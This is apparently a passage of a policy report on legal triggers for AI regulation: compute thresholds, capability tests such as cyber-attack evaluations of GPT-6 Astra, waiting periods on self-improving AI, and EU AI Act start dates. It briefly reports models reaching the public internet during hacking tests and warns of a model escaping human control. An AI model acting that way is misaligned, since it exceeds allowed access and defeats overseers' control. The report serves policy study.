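After three years, the fixed threshold is 1/1,250 of the largest run, and the one the agency updated by rule is 1/250. The agency complied with the law, but its threshold still ended up much closer to the fixed one than to the one set by formula. When the agency's rule took effect, halfway through the third year, the new threshold was already 11 times too low.

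The agency could do better by setting its threshold to allow for expected growth. If it had assumed fivefold growth during the rulemaking, and growth had turned out to be fourfold, its threshold would have been about 40% too high. With sixfold growth, it would have been about a quarter too low. Either error is small compared with a factor of 11. The danger is that training runs might stop growing for a time, which would leave the threshold too high until the agency completed another rulemaking.

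The relative threshold is therefore clearly better on size, but it can release a model from regulation even though the model's capabilities haven't changed. At the start of the three years, the original 10^27 model is the most advanced in the world, and all three countries regulate it. After about 17 months, the relative threshold passes 10^27 and the second country stops regulating the model. If it could help a novice make a pathogen at the start, it still can. Larger models may have appeared by then, and society may have built better defences, but the formula only measures the growth in model size. The other two countries still regulate the model at the end of the third year.

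New models of equal ability fall below the thresholds sooner. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer can match the original model using less compute than the relative threshold after about seven months, and less than the fixed threshold after a year. If efficiency only doubles each year, the fixed threshold continues to cover such models for more than three years, but the relative threshold still stops covering them after one.

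A formula could instead lower the threshold as efficiency improves, which the May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have done. In the example, a threshold that started at 10^26 and fell tenfold a year would reach 10^23 after three years. In 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, so such a law would cover a great many models.

No one knows the right rate for adjusting a threshold to gains in training efficiency. Across Epoch AI's 80% interval, the threshold after three years could be anywhere from about 10^25 to less than 10^21, a difference of more than 15,000 times. Estimates of how fast training runs are growing range from fourfold to sixfold a year, which makes a difference of only about 3.4 times over the same three years. A legislature can reasonably index a threshold to the size of the largest runs, but not yet to efficiency.

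A statute with a relative threshold could keep each covered model on the list until a regulator finds it safe to release. This would deal with the 10^27 model in the example, but the list of covered models would grow again. At Kumar and Manning's rate of 14 to 16 models a year, it would hold about 60 after four years, not far short of the 81 they expect above a fixed threshold of 10^26 by the end of 2028. The list would still leave out a new model that matched an old one using a hundredth of the compute.

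## Capability triggers and who measures them

A capability trigger imposes a legal duty based on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. For example, a law triggered by the ability to break into company networks autonomously would cover a small model that can do this but not a much larger one that can't.

Drafting a capability trigger means describing a threat, choosing a relevant test, setting a score or a judgement as the threshold, and attaching a duty to crossing it. For example, a legislature worried about attacks on power companies could choose a simulated company network as its test and set the threshold at one successful break-in in ten attempts. Any developer whose model reached that threshold would have to guard the model's weights against theft. So far, developers have made most of the choices in these steps.

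### From company promises to statutes

Capability triggers began as voluntary promises. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, set out the general formula in 2024, that if a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place. Transformer quotes Karnofsky's example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Its developer could release it only if a "determined actor would reliably fail" to get such advice from it, and would have to store the weights so that terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them.

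These promises became known as if-then commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies pledged to publish thresholds for severe risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the pledge's condition that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

An if-then commitment creates a duty that applies only once an AI has a specified dangerous ability, which makes it acceptable to people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is coming. If the ability never appears, the developer has only had to write a plan and run some tests.

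During the debate over SB 1047, Transformer described three views on enforcement. Some people wanted commitments to stay voluntary, some wanted the law to make companies write commitments and keep them, and others wanted governments to write the commitments. Transformer said SB 1047 took the second approach, which it preferred because companies under competitive pressure break voluntary promises but nobody yet knew enough to put particular tests into law. California's SB 53 also takes this approach, making large developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The weakness of this approach is that the legal duty is only as strict as the threshold the company writes.

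### Choosing the test

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The definition includes no test or score, so somebody has to decide which results count.

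The best-documented case so far is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

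Zero Energy had no planted way in, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, and it followed many practices that security experts recommend. But it had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. It is also a single simulated network, so it is better evidence on the second part of OpenAI's definition than on the first, which refers to many real systems.

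A different test could have led to the opposite conclusion. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware in a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, and on full attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. The table combines figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with AISI's result.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Solved on no run | Solved on all 11 completed runs |
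| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra would have stayed below a statutory threshold set at solving one Elite challenge, but it would have crossed one based on Zero Energy every time. The older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, which is a reason not to base a legal duty on a tester's difficulty labels.

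It also matters whether a trigger uses a pass mark or a running score. In April 2026, AISI reported results on an easier 32-step attack called The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A threshold that counted only finished attacks would have given no warning before Mythos, even though the number of steps completed was already rising. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses a similar dispute over whether AI abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because researchers use all-or-nothing measures. It argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. A drafter could use the running score to trigger closer monitoring and a finished attack to trigger the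 heavier duty.

### How hard the tester tries

A test result is a lower limit on what a model can do, because testers with more time, money or skill might have got more out of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures. With a 15-hour limit, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would also have counted as failures.

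The number of attempts has a similar effect. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. A tester who stopped after ten attempts would often miss an ability that a criminal with the budget for 100 attempts would almost certainly find.

Even AISI's tests use very different token budgets. Its runs on The Last Ones went up to 100 million tokens. Its estimates of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete used a limit of 2.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Each budget may be sensible for its purpose, but a statute that sets a passing score without a budget lets whoever runs the test determine much of the threshold.

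Testers must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, so its results describe the model's underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with it. That is the right choice for a rule about protecting weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards. Tests for a rule about public release need to include the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts, and may catch many of the roughly one in 12 requests that Astra didn't refuse, but it's hard to say whether the whole system meets Karnofsky's standard that a determined attacker would "reliably fail".

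Realistic testing has its own risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during outside hacking tests with reduced safeguards. A law that requires thorough testing therefore also needs rules for the tests.

### Who runs the test, and when

Astra's timeline shows how much still depends on the developer. OpenAI published its preliminary finding in August 2026, before the model came out, and declared at the start of September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from 10 to 13 November, but published its supporting results three months after OpenAI's declaration and two weeks after the launch. AISI isn't a regulator, and its finding had no legal effect of its own. OpenAI had written the threshold, decided that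 its model had crossed it, and judged its own safeguards good enough for release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which it recommends the leading developers adopt soon, would give auditors more information and rely less on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A statute that requires an independent audit today would therefore still depend partly on the audited company's honesty. The paper also proposes barring companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

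It also matters which version of a model is tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. Chance could explain a gap that size, but the later version also solved an industrial control test that every earlier model had failed. If a developer tests once and keeps training, the result may describe a model it no longer uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

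### When the result is unclear

OpenAI preliminarily found in August that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it stepped up tests of its safeguards and security to suit a model with those abilities. This was the cautious choice, and a developer with a rival about to launch might have waited for a clearer result.

A statute's burden of proof can determine what happens when test results are unclear. If the duty applies only when a developer finds that its model has a dangerous ability, an unclear result triggers nothing, and the developer benefits from testing lightly. Applying the duty unless the developer can rule the ability out gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, because an unclear result then triggers the duty. This second version will sometimes burden harmless models. Raman and colleagues accept that drawback, recommending margins of safety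 and preferring thresholds that are "good, not perfect" to waiting for better ones.

They also describe capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 for thresholds based mainly on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. These would account for safeguards and for how many people are able and willing to misuse a model. But risk estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions, and Raman and colleagues warn that the estimates may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line. A developer could probably defend an estimate on either side of such a threshold, so capability seems the better legal trigger even if the legislature's main concern is risk.

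### A company that rewrites its own trigger

A company can also change a voluntary commitment before keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a public statement in November (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

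A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes stopping or pausing AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this promise has no threshold, test or outside judge.

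Whether or not the decision was right, the commitment to pause failed as one would expect of a private trigger. It was easy to keep while dangerous abilities were far off and became harder to keep as they got closer, and the company it bound had the power to remove it. A law that binds every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of obeying, at least within its own borders. But a law that only requires each developer to follow its own published policy doesn't solve the problem unless it also limits how and when the developer can revise that policy.

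### Waiting periods for AI that builds AI

Most capability triggers apply when a company releases a model to the public. But one of the risks that worry developers most arises before release, when a company uses its newest model internally to build a better one, which then builds another. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on this process, known as recursive self-improvement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the report warns that a breakthrough perhaps two years away could produce a model that escapes human control.

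Amodei's November essay outlines legislation with five elements, including a speed limit on self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. The trigger is an advance in ability, and the wait gives testers time to find problems before the model affects its successors.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the wait could lengthen over time. It applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), and Anthropic decides which models those are. The company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

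annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a tighter design. The developer files a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. It may then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. The rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. There is a minimum level of ability, so that harmless models escape, and a penalty for a developer that wrongly claims its model isn't covered. In an emergency the auditor could release a single version early to deal with a specific incident.

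Comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait prevents a developer from avoiding the wait by releasing a series of small improvements. Suppose "substantially" means a score at least 10% higher, and each model scores 4% higher than the one before. No model would ever have to wait if it were compared only with its predecessor, but the third model scores 12.5% higher than the last one that waited, so it has to wait. Someone still has to choose the test that produces the score.

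Critics mainly object that the delay would be too short. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström calculates more crudely that if dangerous abilities are six model generations away, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

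These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI would improve itself, but the reason for the small effect is convincing: a wait on the newest model doesn't slow work with older ones. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stronger rule, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. A California proposal, discussed in a later section, would cap self-improvement more directly. Longer waits might also make testing more useful, since some problems appear only when many copies of a model work together or one runs for a long time.

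### Compute first, tests second

A capability trigger can catch a dangerous model that better training methods have kept below a compute threshold. But it applies only once there is a model to test, and by then someone could already have stolen the weights. Tests also find only the dangers they are designed to detect. Raman and colleagues object that company frameworks concentrate on catastrophic misuse and leave out harms such as large-scale discrimination.

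The common approach is to use compute as a first filter and tests as a second. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed this in 2024. A developer planning a very large run would have to report it, secure its systems and prepare tests. The test results would then determine the heavier duties, including which safeguards the model needs. The European Union has a version of this, since its Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

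The second stage also becomes outdated. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. At the faster rate, it would grow about 14-fold during an 18-month rulemaking. A test that every new model passes can still show that a model has reached the level it tests for, but not how far beyond that level the model has gone. A law with several capability thresholds therefore needs a supply of harder tests and someone with the power to adopt them.

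The two-stage design can also miss capable models, because nobody has to test a model whose training compute falls below the filter. That made sense when running the tests was the main expense, but for hacking, at least, most of the expense now seems to come from building them. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000 in model usage, though a tester would also need staff and a version of the model without safeguards. A study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work would cost far more. A legislature could therefore require cheap automated tests for models well below the compute filter and reserve the expensive ones for models above it.

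## Laws whose start date depends on an event

A legislature can also delay a whole set of duties until an outside event occurs, such as the publication of technical standards. An event-based start determines when the law takes effect for everyone, whereas compute and capability triggers determine which companies or models a law covers. An official usually has to certify that the event has happened. Legislatures have long used this device, and a later section covers its constitutional history in the United States.

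The best recent test of an event-based start date comes from the EU's AI Act. The EU considered one in detail for the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, then rejected it. These systems include software that identifies people by their faces or scores their credit, and AI that works as a safety component in products like medical devices. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier models, already applied when the dispute over high-risk systems began.

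### The Commission's proposal

The high-risk rules require documentation, human oversight and good data management, among other things. The original Act applied them from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses (Annex III) and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I). Companies would mostly comply by following harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents from European standards bodies. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

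By late 2025 the standards were late, and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments proposed on 19 November, would have made the start date depend on readiness:

1. The Commission would decide that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.
2. The rules would apply to the listed uses six months after that decision, and to products twelve months after it.
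3. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late, the rules would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

The dates in the third step are longstop dates, when a duty takes effect even if its triggering event hasn't happened. The table shows how the steps would have worked together.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Rules apply to listed uses | Rules apply to products |
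|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| After 2 August 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission could therefore only have made the rules apply earlier than the longstop dates. The final law passed in July 2026. If it had included this mechanism, even an immediate decision would have brought the rules forward by only about a year, and an immediate decision was unlikely because the standards were missing. The drawback is that a company selling facial recognition software could have planned for December 2027 and then learned that it had six months left.

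The proposal also left "adequate" undefined. Its preamble stated that the measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and Commission guidelines. That wording did not require all three, so the Commission could arguably have started the countdown with guidelines alone. It would also have been judging its own work, since it writes two of the three. The proposal set no deadline for the decision, so the Commission could have let the longstop dates arrive without saying whether it thought companies had what they needed.

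### Why the EU chose fixed dates

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment because it said the amendments were technical and left no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. Member states identified an alternative within three months. In February 2026, the country chairing the Council circulated a draft that removed the mechanism and turned the two longstop dates into fixed start dates.

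The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects 21 member states' reactions to that draft. Germany made the fullest case against the mechanism. It agreed that companies needed the standards first, but thought a flexible start "risks adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". If the mechanism stayed in the law, Germany wanted clear criteria for adequacy and a stronger role for member states in judging it, because national authorities would supervise most of the systems. It preferred a fixed 12-month delay for both groups, which would have started the rules for listed uses four months earlier than the Council's draft.

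Estonia and Ireland also wanted fixed dates for legal certainty, and Denmark, Sweden and Hungary supported the new ones. But Denmark noticed a flaw in the draft. Because it postponed the whole chapter, it also seemed to postpone the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission had already missed its original deadline of 2 February 2026 for those guidelines, and Denmark wanted them at least six months before the rules applied.

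Austria instead proposed starting the duties on time and delaying only the penalties. National authorities could have given guidance or requested corrections in the meantime, and the proposal has some appeal as a way to learn which requirements caused trouble before punishing anyone. But companies would still have had duties whose technical details nobody had settled.

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the law on 29 June. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July contains no certification step. The rules apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council ask the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time", citing legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays.

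The law also addresses Denmark's main complaint by exempting the classification guidelines from the postponement. It gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to monitor systems after sale, three months before the rules start to apply to the listed uses. If the Commission is late again, companies must comply without the guidance unless the legislature passes another delay.

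The EU kept the link between standards and start dates but shifted the risk of late standards onto companies. Under the proposal, a delay in the standards would have postponed companies' duties, up to the longstop. The final law gives companies a date they can plan around, but the standards may not be ready by then. The change looks worthwhile, because the proposal could have moved the dates only slightly.

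It does have a drawback, because the start date also determines which systems are exempt from the rules. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before that date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An early Commission decision would have given companies less time to qualify for this exemption. Spain objected that the exemption leaves older systems without effective oversight, and asked that all of them comply by August 2030. The final law sets that deadline only for systems intended for public authorities.

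The episode is weaker evidence against event-based starts in general. The original date of 2 August 2026 was also fixed, and the legislature had to pass a new law to postpone it because the standards weren't ready. It finished 25 days before that date. Finland had warned in February that adding other topics to the package could push its adoption closer to the date. A well-drafted event-based start in the original Act might have avoided the rush.

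### Waiting until compliance is cheap

The Omnibus would have delayed the rules until documents that make compliance easier were available. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes an "automatability trigger," under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools have automated enough of the compliance work to bring its cost below a set level. O'Keefe and Frazier say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, and they intend the proposal to appeal to both sides.

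O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to take over many compliance tasks that people can do at a computer, such as testing models, watching for security incidents and filing reports. Other costs would remain, because software can't replace people where a rule requires human testers or guards at a data centre, and it can't shorten a compulsory waiting period like the one Amodei proposes. A few months earlier, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm had gone further in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), arguing that automation would bring most compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain than Ohm does, and they point out that a future fall in costs doesn't settle what to do until then.

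Their example is an imaginary bill that fines anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It covers models that took more than $10 million of compute to train and that make a person without advanced biology training 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Testing for this currently takes human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The bill would therefore stay dormant until one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed which:

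- could tell whether the bill covered a given model, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives;
- was available to every regulated company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a person could easily review.

The numbers are only illustrations, but the design has an advantage over compute and revenue thresholds. Those thresholds limit a law to companies that can probably afford it, while a price cap limits the cost itself. At $10,000, the test would add 0.1% to the cost of a $10 million training run. If the law passed early, software companies would also know that a market for such tools was coming.

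The sample clause is harder to satisfy than it looks. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to run it on about 300 dangerous models without missing any. The export rule would come very late if it had to wait until 300 models could help a novice make a pathogen. Testers could use many variants of a few models, but these would be a less reliable guide to how the test performs on a new one. The Secretary has "reasonable discretion" and might accept weaker evidence, in which case the decision would depend more on the Secretary's judgement than on the precise error rates.

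O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools that make regulation cheap. They also warn that a malicious developer could use an automated pathogen test as a training signal, rewarding a model for becoming more dangerous. They expect regulators to have trouble measuring how much money a tool would save.

An experiment with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules illustrates the measurement problem. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) compares automated checks with a manual audit of one chatbot. The automated version reproduced all of the audit's findings in 18 hours instead of 72, but 14 of the 18 hours were human review, and it left out some of the Act's duties, including quality management. A regulator could call this a 75% saving in time or point out that people still did most of the remaining work. The saving also applies only to finding problems, not to fixing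 them. One of the findings was that nobody oversaw the chatbot, and the company would still have to pay for that oversight.

The incentives are also circular, because companies will pay for a compliance tool once the law applies to them, but the law applies only once the tool exists. Large AI developers are among those best able to build the tool, but any that would rather avoid the law have a reason not to build it. O'Keefe and Frazier's remedies include subsidised computing for toolmakers and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product if someone develops it. Such funding would be close to essential for a law with an automatability trigger.

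### What an event-based start needs

The Commission's proposal and the sample clause have almost opposite weaknesses.

| | Commission's proposal | O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | European Commission | US Secretary of Commerce |
| Criteria | "Adequate" measures | Error rates, price, availability, readable summary |
| Deadline for deciding | None | None |
| Notice after the decision | 6 or 12 months | 1 month |
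| Longstop | December 2027 and August 2028 | None |

Ideally, the certifier should neither produce the event nor gain from its delay. This is hard to arrange because the people who know most about a standard or a testing tool usually helped to make it. Germany's suggestion of involving the national authorities that would enforce the rules is a reasonable compromise. The choice of certifier also matters less if the criteria are clear and measurable.

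Neither text sets a deadline for deciding, though this is the easiest of these elements to add. A statute could require the certifier to publish a decision, with reasons, every six months. Legislators and courts could then examine a refusal, whereas an official who never decides leaves them little to challenge.

The longstop brings the law into force on a set date even if the official does nothing, so an administration that dislikes the law cannot keep it dormant indefinitely. If the date is too close, as it arguably was in the Omnibus, the certification hardly matters, and if it is ten years away, the certifier effectively decides when regulation begins. A date alone may also be too slow for dangerous AI abilities. A legislature could start the duties when compliance becomes cheap, when a model crosses a capability threshold, or on the longstop date, whichever comes first.

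A legislature can still change a longstop date. The original AI Act's date of 2 August 2026 was as firm as the 2 December 2027 date that replaced it.

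## The European Union's threshold and the Commission's power to change it

Moving the start dates for high-risk systems took a new EU law. The Commission can adjust the AI Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models more quickly, because the Act lets it change their compute threshold by delegated act. By the summer of 2025, France, Germany and a number of experts were asking for a revision, but the Commission hasn't yet made one. The threshold is still 10^25 operations, the figure in the Act that negotiators agreed on in December 2023.

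### A model above the threshold

Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act's preamble, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Nobody can make that comparison before a model is trained, so Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would exceed this threshold, since training it takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

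The procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a consolidated text that includes the amendments of July 2026. The two-week notification period starts when a company's model meets the condition or the company learns that it will, and the notification must include the information that demonstrates this. The condition is having high-impact capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. A company whose model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train but matched the best models would also have to notify, though it would have to judge the model's capabilities without a numerical threshold.

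It isn't obvious when a company "knows" that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues divide the run-up to training into stages. Three months or more before training, the company has only a rough idea of the model's size. Two to six weeks before, small experiments have made its compute estimate more reliable. They recommend that the company give notice once it commits its chips to a final configuration, between a few days and two weeks before the run begins.

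If the company in the example does this on 1 March and starts training on 10 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March. If the run takes 53 days, as in the earlier example, the Commission learns of the model about seven weeks before training ends. It can prepare for an evaluation in that time but cannot yet conduct one, so Erben and colleagues want companies to send more detail after training and again when the model is final.

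The early date makes it harder for the company to contest the classification. Article 52 lets it present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. But the company must do so with its notification, when it may have no test results. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest comparing the planned model's architecture or functions with those of existing models.

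The wording also leaves some doubt about what the company has to disprove, since the presumption concerns capabilities while the arguments in Article 52 concern risks. A company could accept that its model is among the most capable and argue that something about it removes the risks. The more natural argument is that the model is too far behind the frontier to pose them, which gets easier to argue each year the threshold stays the same.

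If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, it must reject them, and the model stays in the class. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision and doesn't suspend the company's duties in the meantime. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, and its model is regulated if the case is unclear.

A company in this position must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These duties add to those for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. No harmonised standard covers them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline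 last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models and had pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice instead.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to punish companies that ignore these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, 3% is the larger figure.

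According to a European Commission FAQ, the Act will apply to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 only from 2 August 2027. This includes practically all of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists as above the 10^25 threshold, so counts of such models overstate how many are subject to enforceable duties today.

### A model below the threshold

The small distilled model from the earlier example falls well below the threshold, so its developer sends no notification unless it thinks the model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative, after learning that the developer should have reported the model, or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

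When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative or after an alert, it must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The table applies these criteria to the distilled model. Their text comes from *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex.

| Criterion | The distilled model |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 20 billion, a twentieth of its teacher's |
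| Quality or size of the training data | 5 trillion tokens, a fifth of them from the teacher |
| Training compute, or cost, time or energy | 1.4 × 10^24 operations, a seventh of the threshold |
| Types of input and output | Text, in this example |
| Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, access to tools | Depends on testing |
| Reach in the EU market | Presumed high once available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
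| Number of registered end-users | No figure set |

Most of the size measures in the table count against designation, even though the Commission's power to designate is meant to catch models that are more dangerous than their size suggests. The Commission would have to rely on test results, the quality of the teacher's data or the number of users. It can do this because the annex gives the criteria no weights. The European Commission FAQ notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive".

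Wide use creates a different kind of risk. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot with a slight political slant does little harm to one person but could shift public debate if millions use it, even if it isn't especially capable. They propose that developers above certain thresholds report monthly user numbers to the regulator.

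They consider reach a legally feasible criterion, to use alongside others where appropriate. A company whose model is designated mainly for its reach might still have grounds to object, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A widely used model with unremarkable capabilities doesn't easily fit that definition, even though Article 51 allows designation for equivalent capabilities or an equivalent "impact".

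Designation isn't necessarily permanent. If the Commission designates the distilled model on 1 June, its developer can request a reassessment on or after 1 December. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must take it into account but can decline to reassess. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

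Article 52 gives this right to ask for a review only to developers of designated models. The company with the 3.6 × 10^25 model could argue its case only once, with its notification. If the Commission rejected its arguments, the article contains no procedure for trying again three years later, when the model may be far behind the frontier. The company's best hope of leaving the class may then be a higher threshold, so the updating clause matters more than it would if every developer could ask for a review.

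It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version.

### How the number would change

To raise the threshold to 10^26, for example, the Commission would follow the procedure in Article 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces with the July 2026 amendments. The steps are the usual ones for a delegated act, but Parliament and the Council each have three months to object instead of two, and either can extend the period by another three. The change can take effect sooner if both say early that they won't object.

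If the Commission adopted the delegated act on 1 February 2027, the new threshold could take effect at the start of May, or at the start of August if Parliament or the Council took the extra time. The later date would fall just before the AI Act's duties start to apply to older models. A company with a 2024 model trained using between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations therefore has reason to care whether the Commission acts by about the end of January.

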